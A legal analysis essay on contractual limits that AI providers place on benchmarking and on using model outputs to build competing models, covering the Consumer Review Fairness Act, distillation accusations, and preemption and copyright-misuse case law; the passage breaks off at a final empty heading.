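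The ruling could still help a state challenge an AI provider. The attorney general did not have to wait for a customer to complain. One of the two laws also defines fraud to include "unconscionable contractual provisions", which a state could use to attack a clearly written ban. The judge did not decide whether such an argument would succeed.

Another possible limit came from the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a model law for states that only Maryland and Virginia had adopted by 2003. A 2002 amendment to the model text makes a term unenforceable to the extent that it stops an end user from lawfully discussing generally available software in public. According to FindLaw's article, a magazine reviewer might not count as an end user. The amendment also refers to transactions in which "a copy" is made available, which describes downloaded weights better than a hosted model, because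 customers never receive a copy of a hosted model.

### The Consumer Review Fairness Act

Congress addressed bans on reviews more directly in the *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016*. The Act makes certain contract terms void from the start and makes it unlawful to offer a contract containing them. It applies to a benchmark restriction only if the restriction meets several conditions.

**The contract must be a form contract**, meaning one with standardised terms that a company uses to sell or lease goods or services and imposes on an individual who has no meaningful chance to negotiate. Terms that a customer accepts by clicking a button are the obvious case. The Act excludes contracts with employees and independent contractors, so it would not help a tester hired by the provider. It also may not help someone on a free plan, if a court decided that the provider was not selling that person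 anything.

**The reviewer must be an individual who is a party to the contract.** The lawyer Kyle Mitchell wrote in *Specifically Regulating Standardized Contracting* (2021) that the Act probably prohibits DeWitt clauses in licences that consumers and small customers accept without negotiation. He was unsure whether the word "individual" excludes all contracts between businesses. This matters a lot for AI because providers usually sell API access on business terms. But a person who accepts business terms in their own name is still an individual, and the Act's definition does not require the person to be buying household goods.

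**The term must restrict a covered communication.** The Act defines this as a review, a "performance assessment" or a similar analysis of the company's goods, services or conduct. A benchmark score clearly fits that definition. However, the Act protects communicating an assessment and does not expressly give anyone a right to carry one out. Fireworks AI could argue that its clause only limits how customers may use its computers. A customer could reply that nobody can publish benchmark results without running the benchmark, so the clause still "restricts the ability" to communicate them. The customer's argument fits the Act's purpose better, but the company's is also serious.

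**The exceptions may not apply.** A contract can still protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which could matter if a tester has access to an unreleased model. It can also forbid content that is "clearly false or misleading". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says an opinion is unlikely to meet that standard just because the company disagrees with it. A provider can therefore ban clearly false benchmarks without requiring its approval for every benchmark.

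A company can break the Act without threatening anyone. The FTC warns that an illegal clause is enough for an enforcement action, and that knowing violations can lead to financial penalties. In a 2023 case that Tennessee brought against a solar company, the company admitted that its contract broke the Act, but said that it had not realised this and that its lawyer had approved the clause. *Form “Non-Disparagement” Clause Violated Consumer Review Fairness Act* (Goldman, 2023) reports that these excuses did not persuade the court. They are therefore unlikely to help an AI company that bans benchmarking in its consumer terms.

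However, only public authorities can enforce the Act directly. Daly and Poligo (2017) note in *New Federal Statute Limits Ability to Protect Business Reputations* that it gives customers no right to sue, and that the Congressional Budget Office expected the FTC to bring only a small number of cases. They thought private lawyers would try to use violations of the Act to bring claims under state consumer laws. The Act leaves those laws in place, including a 2014 California law on consumer reviews that ZwillGen's *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms* mentions.

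### A lone researcher and an institute

Suppose a researcher in Ohio opens a Luma API account in her own name, pays by card and accepts the standard terms. She runs 200 prompts through Luma and two rival models, then posts the scores on her blog without asking for consent.

*People v. Network Associates* gives her little help, because Luma's restriction is in the contract. The Act is much more promising, because she is an individual who paid for the service and could not negotiate, and her scores assess the service's performance. The ban on publishing them is probably void, and she could use that as a defence if Luma brought a claim. Luma might rely on its separate ban on conducting benchmarks, since her tests were not part of an integration. She would then need a court or arbitrator to accept the broader reading of the Act.

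If Luma closed her account, she would be in a weaker position. The Act also voids terms that impose "a penalty or fee" for a review, and she could call the closure a penalty. But Luma might say it closed the account because of unusual traffic, which its terms allow, and the Act doesn't oblige a company to keep serving a customer. Her blog post could stay up, but she would have to persuade the FTC or a state attorney general to take up her case. Even if one did, she might wait a long time before she could test the next version.

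Her position also changes if she opens the account for her university, because the university is then the party to the contract and the Act protects individuals who are parties. She could argue that the terms also bound her personally, but Mitchell, for one, found that point uncertain.

Suppose a testing institute negotiates early access to a model, and the agreement requires the provider's written approval before the institute publishes any results. The Act does not apply, because the institute is not an individual and had a chance to bargain over the terms. Mitchell reads the law as allowing a negotiated contract to forbid reviews outright. The New York ruling does not help the institute either, because its lawyers read the restriction and knew that it came from the provider.

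The institute has to get its protection from the agreement itself. It could ask for the right to publish after giving the provider, for example, 14 days to point out errors, which is close to what Snowflake now allows everyone. It should also check terms that are easier to miss. OpenAI's standard business agreement does not list benchmarks among its restrictions, but it forbids either side from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. An institute on those terms could publish a score, but might need permission to explain that OpenAI had given it special access, which readers would want to know when judging the result.

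An institute that clicked to accept standard terms falls between these two cases. It had no more power to negotiate than the lone researcher, but it is an organisation, and the Act's definition of a form contract refers to terms imposed on "an individual". Relying on the Act would therefore be unwise, even though such organisations are more likely than individuals to have the money and staff for a thorough test. European law separately gives lawful users of a program a right to study and test it, and antitrust law may limit some attempts to suppress comparisons.

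## Bans on using a model to build a competing one

Competitive-use bans are far more common than benchmark restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic both have one, though neither lists benchmarking among the uses it forbids. Google also has one, as does SpaceXSI, which makes the chatbot Grok and was called xAI until mid-2026. The wording varies so much that a firm could do the same thing with all four companies' models and break only one contract.

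### What each provider forbids

The clauses differ mainly in what they forbid customers to build. Google's terms for the Gemini API forbid only competing models, while Anthropic's commercial terms also forbid competing products. Some terms forbid customers to use the outputs to develop almost any AI, whether or not it competes with the provider.

The bans also differ in whether they restrict use of the service or use of its outputs. The difference usually matters little, because people use a chat model mainly by reading its outputs, but it can matter when a company uses outputs generated for someone else. OpenAI defines a business customer's output as the response to input from that customer or its users. A company that trained a model on ChatGPT answers that strangers had posted online would therefore not obviously break OpenAI's ban, even if it had an OpenAI account.

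The table sets out the main clauses. Microsoft's comes from the version of its consumer Services Agreement that took effect in September 2023.

| Contract | What is restricted | Forbidden act | Protected target | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business agreement, May 2025 | Output | Developing AI models | Models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | In-house classifiers and similar models; customising OpenAI's own models |
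| OpenAI, terms for individuals, January 2026 | Output | Developing models | Models that compete with OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | Service | Building, or helping others to build | Any competing product or service, including AI models | Anthropic's express approval |
| Google, Gemini API terms, March 2026 | Service | Developing models | Models that compete with services such as the Gemini API | None |
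| Google, general terms, July 2026 | Output | Developing models or related AI technology | Any machine-learning model, competing or not | None |
| SpaceXSI, acceptable use policy, August 2026 | Service and output | Developing, or helping others to develop | Models, products or services that compete "directly or indirectly" | None |
| SpaceXSI, enterprise terms, October 2026 | Output | Training | Any AI system, competing or not | Permission in an order form |
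| Microsoft, consumer agreement, September 2023 | Service and output | Creating, training or improving | Any other AI service | None |

OpenAI has the most detailed exceptions, which its business agreement calls the "Permitted Exception". A business may use outputs to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as it does not distribute those models or offer them commercially to anyone else. It may also use outputs to fine-tune, or further train, models that OpenAI lets customers customise. This fine-tuning brings OpenAI more business and produces no independent rival. Both exceptions go back at least to August 2023, when OpenAI (2023) used nearly the same words.

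Google's general terms are much broader than its terms for the Gemini API. Google (2026) forbids users to build machine-learning models or similar technology with anything its AI generates, even if the result doesn't compete with Google's products. The clause is in a list of ways to abuse or disrupt Google's services, so a user could argue that it doesn't cover harmless projects. But Google wrote it as an example of abuse, which makes that argument harder. If the general terms conflict with a particular service's terms, the service's terms apply. A developer who uses the API may therefore have more freedom than someone who types the same request into a consumer product.

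The policy of SpaceXSI (2026) covers "machine learning models or any products or services that compete with SpaceXSI". It is unclear whether "that compete with SpaceXSI" also applies to the models. If it doesn't, customers may not develop any machine-learning model at all. Under SpaceXSI's enterprise terms, a business may not train any AI system on outputs, competing or not, unless its order form allows it.

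The phrase "directly or indirectly" adds to the uncertainty because SpaceXSI has products other than models, including Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. A publisher that used Grok to help write a reference website might be competing with SpaceXSI without developing any AI.

Providers often have a second clause that covers distillation. OpenAI counts "model extraction or stealing attacks" as forbidden reverse engineering. Google forbids Gemini API customers to extract or replicate the underlying models, and SpaceXSI's policy bans "distilling" by name. A provider might be able to rely on such a clause even if it could not show that a copied model competed with its own.

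### How the bans have changed

Some providers have narrowed their bans since 2023. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred customers from using the covered services to develop any machine-learning models or related technology. The ban in the Gemini API terms now covers only competing models, although the general terms still contain a broad ban on using outputs.

Meta went further in its licence for Llama 2, released in July 2023, which forbade users to improve any other large language model with Llama 2 or its outputs. Meta dropped that ban a year later, in the licence for Llama 3.1. Developers could train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distributed the result, they had to begin its name with "Llama". Meta was giving the weights away, so it had less revenue to lose to a copy than a company selling API access did, and the new licence gave developers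 a reason to choose Llama.

xAI's terms changed in a less tidy way. Earlier consumer terms from xAI covered models and services that compete with the company, but did not mention indirect competition in that clause. In May 2026 xAI's business terms also ruled out products that were merely similar to one of its services. The current policy drops "similar" and covers indirect competition and helping others, which may not leave customers any freer.

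### Three hard cases

Training a chatbot on another chatbot's answers in order to sell a competing product breaks every clause in the table. Other uses are much harder to classify, partly because the clauses do not explain what counts as competing. OpenAI's business agreement, for example, defines many terms but not "compete".

Suppose an engineer at a company building its own chatbot asks a rival's coding assistant to write the chatbot's training program. The company runs that program but never trains the chatbot on the assistant's answers.

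Most of these bans, read literally, cover the engineer. The code is an output, and the engineer is using it to develop a competing model, which OpenAI forbids. The engineer is also using the service to build a competing product, which Anthropic forbids without its approval. The same reading would cover someone who asked the assistant to find a bug in the training program, or perhaps just to explain an error message.

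OpenAI's clause can reasonably be read more narrowly. Its exceptions for classifiers and fine-tuning make most sense as rules about training data, which suggests that OpenAI was thinking about companies that train on its outputs. SpaceXSI's policy, however, probably covers more than training, because it uses the word "develop" where the company's enterprise terms use "train".

A cautious developer would keep rival assistants away from its model-building team or get written permission. Either precaution would be demanding for software companies, because many of them build some AI of their own and coding help is one of the main things they buy from AI providers. Google's general terms would even cover a student who asked a consumer chatbot for 20 lines of code to train a model that recognises handwritten digits. Google is very unlikely to object, but if it did, the student would have to argue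 that homework is not abuse.

Providers' terms differ widely on whether a firm may use a model's output to train a narrow classifier. For example, an insurer might ask a model to label 50,000 customer emails as claims, complaints or general questions, then train a small program on those labels to sort future emails cheaply.

OpenAI's business agreement allows the insurer's project. The email sorter probably doesn't compete with OpenAI, and even if it did, the exception for in-house classifiers would apply. Anthropic's commercial terms and Google's Gemini API terms have no such exception, but the insurer probably doesn't need one, because both bans cover only competing models. SpaceXSI's enterprise terms forbid the project unless the insurer has negotiated permission.

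If the insurer starts selling the sorter to other insurers, OpenAI's exception no longer covers it. The insurer is not automatically in breach, because the ban still applies only to competing models. But OpenAI could argue that classifiers can compete with its products, since the exception would otherwise be pointless. OpenAI offers tools for classifying text, such as one that flags harmful content, so a company selling a general content filter would be at more risk than one selling a sorter for insurance emails.

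The exception also requires that the classifier be used to sort data. If the insurer trained the small model to write replies to the emails instead, the exception would not apply, and the insurer would have to rely entirely on the argument that its model did not compete with OpenAI's.

Companies that build products on someone else's model face a different problem when the model's developer later enters their market. Suppose a start-up uses Claude to power a tool that flags risky clauses in contracts, and two years later Anthropic launches its own contract-review tool.

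The start-up was not building a competing product when it began, because Anthropic had no rival product then. But software companies usually keep developing their products. If the start-up uses Claude to add a feature the week after Anthropic launches its own product, it is arguably accessing the service to build a competing product, even though its plans have not changed.

The start-up could argue that Anthropic expressly lets customers use its services "to power products and services" that they offer to their own customers, and that powering an existing product is different from building a new one. This is a sensible reading, but the permission is subject to the rest of the contract, including the ban. Anthropic's promise not to apply changes to its terms retroactively would not help, because the market changed while the terms stayed the same.

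OpenAI's business agreement and Google's Gemini API terms restrict this start-up less. Both concern competing models, so the start-up can keep calling the API after the provider launches a similar tool. It would have a problem only if it also trained its own model. If it had trained one on OpenAI's outputs before OpenAI entered the market, it could argue that the model did not compete when it was developed, but that would be harder to argue for a version retrained afterwards.

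A provider could remove most of this uncertainty by judging each product against what the provider sold when the customer began building it, but none of the clauses in the table does this. The start-up's position also depends on whether courts would enforce the ban and whether the provider simply cuts off its access.

### Why providers want the bans

Copying some of a leading model's abilities can cost far less than training the model did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. If a rival can buy the model's answers for a tiny fraction of that and train a good substitute on them, it can charge less because it has much less to recover. The original developer might then struggle to pay for its next model. Economists call it free-riding when one company pays for something and another gets much of the benefit.

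In an early example from March 2023, Stanford University researchers used an OpenAI model to produce 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500. They spent less than $100 on computing to train a small Meta model on the results. In their preliminary tests, the new model, Alpaca, followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did. The researchers did not allow commercial use, citing OpenAI's ban on developing competing models as one reason.

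Alpaca is weaker evidence that models can be copied cheaply than its low cost suggests. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested similar imitations of ChatGPT later in 2023. Human raters thought they were about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had mostly learned its style and had closed little of the gap on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

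Copying works better when the copier starts with a strong model. In January 2025 a group that included Stanford researchers trained an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba on just 1,000 questions, with worked reasoning from Google's Gemini. This training, together with a method for making the model think for longer, roughly doubled its score on a hard mathematics contest. The extra training was cheap, but Alibaba had already paid to train the original model. Distillation can therefore save a competent developer a lot of work, but a small set of answers will not turn a weak model into a leading one.

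The free-riding argument supports a ban on distilling a competing model fairly well, but it supports a ban on competing products much less. The start-up with the contract tool pays Anthropic every time a customer uses it, and it copies none of the model's abilities. Stopping the start-up would protect Anthropic's own contract tool from competition rather than protect the company's investment in training.

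Providers also say that copies may lose their safeguards. A developer might train its model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon. Someone distilling the model chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. If they release the weights, neither they nor the developer can force everyone who has a copy to add the safeguards back.

This is a serious concern, but it doesn't fit the wording of the bans well. A copy without safeguards is just as dangerous if a hobbyist makes it and never competes with anyone. A careful rival could include the refusals in its training data or add other safeguards. A clause written mainly for safety would restrict unsafe copies, whoever made them, and would have no reason to cover a contract-review tool.

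### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the model, which works out at under 700 exchanges per account. An exchange here means a request and Claude's response. By Anthropic's count, the three companies' shares were very uneven:

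| Developer | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Anthropic said the companies were mainly after Claude's abilities in coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. It said DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades to train a model without copying Claude's own answers, so the accusation covers more than imitation.

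In a memo to the US House select committee on China the same month, OpenAI similarly accused DeepSeek of continuing to free-ride on American developers' work through distillation.

The three companies that Anthropic named did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the allegation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That explanation is plausible for text from the open web, but it would not explain thousands of accounts sending requests directly to Claude.

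Anthropic is well placed to count the exchanges because they took place on its own service, but outsiders can't easily check who controlled the accounts or how those people used the answers. DeepSeek's alleged total, for instance, is about enough to run a 500-problem benchmark 300 times. Running that many tests through fraudulent accounts would be strange, but the total alone is not proof that DeepSeek trained on the answers.

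The number also doesn't measure how much the developers gained. The 2025 experiment with Gemini used only 1,000 examples, so DeepSeek's 150,000 alleged exchanges could be quite valuable if they were well chosen, even though they were less than 1% of the total. If Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, casual use or ordinary testing seems unlikely to explain MiniMax's large total.

Anthropic could object to these accounts without the competitive-use ban, because its commercial terms also require customers to follow its policy on supported countries, and it does not offer Claude in China. If the accusations are right, the developers broke that rule whatever they did with the answers. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a customer in a supported country who used Claude openly and then built something that happened to compete.

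### Training on other people's work

Critics find the free-riding argument hard to accept from companies that trained their models on other people's books, articles and code, often without permission. In evidence to a British House of Lords committee, made public in January 2024, OpenAI said it would be impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material. A novelist could make much the same complaint about OpenAI that OpenAI makes about DeepSeek: she did the hard work, and a company used the result to build something that may compete with her.

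Some publishers had similar clauses. The New York Times changed its terms of service in August 2023 to forbid using its articles to train AI. That December, it sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had used millions of its articles without permission. OpenAI defended its right to train on the newspaper's text while its own terms restricted training on its models' output.

Elon Musk, who ran xAI, responded to Anthropic's 2026 accusations almost at once by saying that Anthropic had stolen training data itself. Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Musk was poorly placed to criticize Anthropic, since xAI's terms had a competitive-use ban too. The judge in the authors' case had also ruled that training on the books was fair use, which copyright law allows, but that building a permanent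 library of pirated copies was not.

Providers can reply that a customer who distils their model has broken a promise, whereas most authors whose work they trained on never had a contract with them. This difference matters legally but has little moral weight, because the authors had no chance to ask for a promise before the training. A better reply is that distillation copies the skill that the provider sells, while a single novel contributes very little to a model trained on millions of texts. But it is a weaker reply to a newspaper whose readers now get their news from a chatbot.

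The critics also point to what providers say about ownership. OpenAI tells customers that they own their outputs but forbids them to use those outputs to develop a competing model. These terms don't strictly contradict each other, because a person can own a house and still be bound by a promise not to run a shop in it. However, a customer who read only the sentence about ownership would be misled about what they were free to do.

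The ownership clauses may also give customers less than they appear to. OpenAI and Anthropic transfer whatever rights they have in the outputs, "if any", and they may have none. Anthropic makes its transfer subject to the customer's compliance with the terms, so it could argue that a customer who broke the competitive-use ban never received any rights Anthropic had in the outputs. OpenAI's business agreement does not include that condition.

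The ban is most clearly unfair where a provider may train on a customer's outputs but the customer may not. OpenAI may use individual users' conversations, including the answers they own, to improve its services unless those users opt out. Google does the same with the free version of the Gemini API in most countries, though not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It still bars users of that free version from using Gemini to develop a rival.

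Business customers usually get more equal treatment, partly because of OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises about training on their data. SpaceXSI's enterprise terms generally bar both sides from training on outputs, subject to the customer's settings and any permission in the order form. The objection that providers reserve the right to use outputs in a way they forbid to customers is therefore strongest for people who pay little or nothing, who also have the least power to negotiate.

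## Whether courts would enforce bans on competitive use

If OpenAI or Anthropic sued a company for training a rival model on the outputs of their models, they could rely on a contract but probably not on copyright. No American court appears to have decided whether the contract alone would be enough to win. The closest rulings concern phone listings, song lyrics, social-media posts and statistics software, and they conflict.

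*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) makes the fullest case that the bans would fail. Peter Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley is the Stanford law professor who found that courts reliably enforce terms accepted by a click. They accept that a provider can form a contract with its customers, but they doubt that courts would enforce a promise not to use a model to build a competitor, or that the promise would bind the people the provider most wants to stop.

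### Henderson and Lemley's argument

The argument starts with who owns the outputs. US copyright protects only works by human authors, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). In March 2023, the US Copyright Office said it would not register material that a machine produced without creative input from a person, and that a prompt usually isn't enough. For example, if someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes and the words. A user who heavily edits an output may own the edited parts, but the provider gets no rights from those edits. Providers also sign over to customers whatever rights they have in the outputs.

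Henderson and Lemley also argue that a competitive-use ban is, in effect, a private copyright. Copyright lets an owner control who copies a work and who makes new works from it. A provider that forbids customers to train on outputs gets much the same control over text it doesn't own.

Federal copyright law may override such a contract, because courts enforce contracts under state law and federal law prevails where the two conflict. Lawyers call this copyright preemption, and it takes two forms:

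- **Express preemption** comes from section 301 of the Copyright Act, which displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. The law firm Skadden (2024) explains that courts usually ask whether the state claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a claim of copyright infringement. Courts disagree about whether a promise in a contract is such an element.
- **Conflict preemption** asks whether enforcing the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. It can apply even if the claim has an extra element.

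Henderson and Lemley think competitive-use bans are the terms most likely to fail both tests. A ban on using a model to impersonate people has a better chance of passing, because it protects privacy and reputation rather than control over copying.

The argument about express preemption has a gap because Section 301 covers only the kinds of work that copyright deals with, and no court has decided whether machine-written text is one of them. If it isn't, the provider's lack of copyright would help its contract claim. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to treat outputs like facts. Facts have no author, yet courts have preempted claims to control the facts in a book or database. Henderson and Lemley admit that one appeals court ruled against preemption in a case about ideas, and they hope other courts will ignore that decision.

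Finally, a contract binds only the people who made it, unlike a copyright, which would bind everyone who came across the text. Model outputs can easily reach people who never agreed to the terms, because users post them and workers hired to write training data sometimes paste in a chatbot's answers without telling anyone. Even a company with an account may not always be acting under the contract. In *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024), a court rejected Meta's claim that a data company had broken its terms by collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages, because the company could reach those pages without logging in.

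The points about ownership and strangers to the contract are well supported. How courts would rule on preemption is much harder to predict, and a provider's claim against its own customer largely depends on that ruling.

### The cases on preemption

A provider would probably cite *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) first. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories, and it sold consumers a cheap version under a licence that barred commercial use. It relied on the licence because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1991 that ordinary phone listings are not original enough for copyright. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the listings online for less than ProCD charged businesses.

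The federal appeals court in Chicago, the Seventh Circuit, ruled for ProCD. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright, because it affects only the parties while a copyright binds everyone. The Supreme Court has never reviewed the decision, and many courts follow it.

The facts of *ProCD* are similar to distillation. ProCD had an expensive product that copyright did not protect, and it sold access on the condition that buyers did not use it to undercut the company. But Easterbrook ruled only on express preemption, although the parties had also argued about conflict preemption, as Henderson and Lemley note. A court that follows *ProCD* could therefore still find that such a contract conflicts with federal law.

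A customer accused of distillation would rely on *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It does not own the lyrics, but its terms restricted copying them from the site. Genius accused Google of getting its transcriptions through another company and showing them in search results. To detect copying, Genius had arranged straight and curly apostrophes in the lyrics to spell "red handed" in Morse code.

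Genius had good evidence of copying, but the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that federal law preempted its contract claim. The court reasoned that Genius was trying to control reproduction and derivative use, which copyright already covers. The Supreme Court declined to hear Genius's appeal in June 2023.

The case differs from distillation somewhat more than Henderson and Lemley suggest when they call it "almost exactly the same scenario." Google displayed the lyrics to the public, while a developer that trains on outputs may never show them to anyone. A provider could argue that its ban restricts how people use the text, not whether they copy it, although training normally involves copying. Genius was also claiming rights that belonged to the lyrics' copyright owners, whom Google said it had paid. The Second Circuit ruled by summary order, which does not bind it in later cases.

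*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) has the broadest reasoning. Bright Data collected public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold them. X did not own the posts, which its users had only licensed it to display, so it sued for breach of its terms and on other state-law grounds. Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, held that federal law preempted the claims because they conflicted with copyright law. X was trying to exclude others from posts it did not own. Its terms would also have removed the public's right of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. And they restricted things that Congress had left free for anyone to copy, such as user names and counts of likes.

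According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Alsup also drew on an earlier warning by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states. The court had said letting companies like LinkedIn decide who may collect public data they don't own risked creating "information monopolies".

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* (2024), the legal scholar Guy Rub welcomes the decision and argues that Alsup was right to ask whether X's terms undercut federal copyright policy. He adds that conflict preemption let the judge avoid many Ninth Circuit rulings that had rejected express preemption as a defence to contract claims.

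A writer on JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, was more sceptical and could not see how restricting user names and likes could lead to preemption, since copyright does not cover them. Henderson and Lemley's answer is that Congress left such things unprotected so that the public could use them, and a private contract that restricts their use defeats that purpose. This seems right for facts but less obviously right for AI outputs, because Congress never considered whether people should be free to copy the outputs of a model that was very expensive to build.

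*X Corp.* has limited authority as precedent. Mealey's *Data Scraper Prevails In Spat With X Corp., Judge Finds Copyright Preemption* reports that Alsup dismissed the whole case but allowed X to amend its complaint, so the order did not finally settle the dispute. One trial judge's ruling also does not bind another. Alsup said that he was not concerned with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies, so his reasoning might not help a large customer that had bargained over its order form.

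Another judge of the same court had enforced a website's terms against a scraper less than two years earlier. In November 2022 he ruled that hiQ Labs had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and by using contractors who set up false accounts. hiQ had earlier won an injunction that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it, but after this ruling it accepted a judgment of $500,000 against it.

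So the result may depend on where the case is heard. Henderson and Lemley count the Second and Sixth Circuits, and "perhaps" the Ninth, among the courts that reject *ProCD*. A provider would much rather sue in Chicago than in New York. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, in the Ninth Circuit, where the law is unsettled. The Ninth Circuit's past rulings on express preemption mostly favour contracts, but it has not decided whether it agrees with Alsup about conflict preemption.

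### Copyright misuse and downloaded weights

A developer that releases its weights might sue for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. The defendant could answer the infringement claim with copyright misuse, a defence that stops owners from using a copyright to control things it does not cover.

The leading case, *Lasercomb America v. Reynolds* (1990), involved software for designing the steel dies that cut and crease cardboard boxes. Lasercomb's standard licence barred customers from building competing software for 99 years. When another firm copied the program and sold its own version, Lasercomb sued. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, the Carolinas and nearby states, held that the licence was copyright misuse and refused to enforce the copyright. The defence succeeded even though the defendants had never agreed to the ban. The court did uphold a separate finding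 of fraud against them.

In *Alcatel USA v. DGI Technologies* (1999), the Fifth Circuit applied the copyright misuse defence against a company that let customers use its telephone-switching software only with its own equipment. A competitor had copied the software to make compatible parts.

Meta's Llama 2 licence, which barred people from using the model to improve other language models, resembled Lasercomb's. It was narrower, because people could still build a rival without using Llama. But a court could have found that Meta was using a copyright in one model to control the development of others. Meta avoided that risk when it dropped the ban in Llama 3.1.

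A model's weights may not be copyrightable. Henderson and Lemley argue that an automated training process sets the numbers, and that the numbers work more like a procedure than a piece of writing. Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of instructions that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Copyright probably protects the software that runs the weights, but users can replace that software.

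Without a copyright, the developer can't threaten to withdraw permission to copy, which is the main threat behind an open licence. It would have to prove a contract with each user. Meta makes people accept its licence before they download Llama from the official source, but others repost models with the terms changed or missing.

Copyright misuse is less useful to someone who trains on the outputs of a hosted model. The provider would be suing for breach of contract, and misuse is a defence against copyright claims, so it would not directly apply. Lawyers could still cite *Lasercomb* to show that courts dislike bans on building rival products. Antitrust law may provide a more direct objection.

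### *SAS Institute v. World Programming*

The best precedent for a provider may be a dispute over statistics software that lasted more than a decade, in which courts in Europe and the United States reached opposite results.

SAS Institute sells data analysis software, and its customers write their programs in SAS's own language. World Programming, a British company, wanted to sell a cheaper product that could run the same programs. It bought copies of a SAS product called the Learning Edition and clicked to accept a licence that allowed only "non-production" use and prohibited reverse engineering. World Programming had no access to SAS's source code, but it studied how the software behaved and wrote its own code to do the same things.

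SAS sued in England, and the English court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice. In May 2012 the EU court ruled that copyright does not protect a program's functions, its programming language or the format of its data files. It also held that a licensee who is using a program in ways the licence allows may observe, study and test it to work out the ideas behind it, and that a contract cannot remove this right. World Programming then won nearly all of the English case.

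SAS did far better in North Carolina, where a jury found that World Programming had broken the licence and committed fraud by accepting terms it did not intend to keep. The jury awarded about $26.4 million, which the court tripled to $79.1 million under the state's law on unfair trade practices. The Fourth Circuit upheld the award in 2017. It did not consider itself bound by the English result, because European law voids some contract terms that North Carolina enforces. It also upheld the trial judge's refusal to ban World Programming's product.

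SAS's American copyright claims failed. The Fourth Circuit set aside the trial court's copyright ruling as moot, and SAS sued again in Texas. In 2023 a different appeals court upheld the dismissal of that case because SAS had not shown that copyright protected the parts it said World Programming had copied. So SAS won $79.1 million for a broken promise about a program whose relevant parts it could not protect by copyright, a result that Henderson and Lemley argue courts should not allow.

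In December 2018 the English High Court refused to enforce SAS's American judgment, partly because British law does not allow the enforcement of multiplied damages. The North Carolina court then barred World Programming from licensing its product to new American customers until it paid, but only as a way to collect the debt. The Fourth Circuit upheld that order in 2020.

#### Would either ruling cover a hosted model?

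The European right would be hard to apply to a hosted model. The EU's software directive gives it to a person with a right to use "a copy" of a program, but someone who sends requests to Claude never gets a copy of Claude. A court might extend the right despite this wording, because its purpose, keeping ideas free, applies equally well to hosted software.

Even if the right applied, it would protect testing better than distillation. A developer that sends a model 500 problems to see how it behaves is fairly clearly studying it, but one that trains on 100,000 of the model's answers is using the program's output, which the directive does not mention. A user who downloads the weights does have a copy, but it is uncertain whether a file of weights counts as a computer program.

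Another European ruling could help providers. PR Aviation ran a website that compared air fares, and it took Ryanair's prices from the airline's site despite terms that forbade this. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU Court of Justice held that if no copyright or database right protected Ryanair's data, EU database law did not limit the contract terms Ryanair could impose, although national law still might. A lack of intellectual property can therefore leave a company in Europe freer to write restrictive contracts, which is nearly the reverse of Henderson and Lemley's argument about American law.

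The American *SAS* ruling would be easier to apply to a hosted model, because it rests on a contractual promise and does not depend on who holds a copy. World Programming clicked to accept a standard licence, as API customers do, and then used the product to build a rival, which is what the bans forbid.

The Fourth Circuit's discussion of the contract was mostly about what the licence terms meant, so it gives limited help against a preemption defence. Other courts have split over bans on reverse engineering. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit struck down a Louisiana law that supported such a ban, while in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced one.

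The fraud finding also greatly increased the award. A company that opens an account to distil a model looks much like World Programming. A customer that signs up to use the model for answering support emails and decides a year later to build a chatbot may have broken the contract, but it did not lie when it accepted the terms.

### Suits and rulings since 2024

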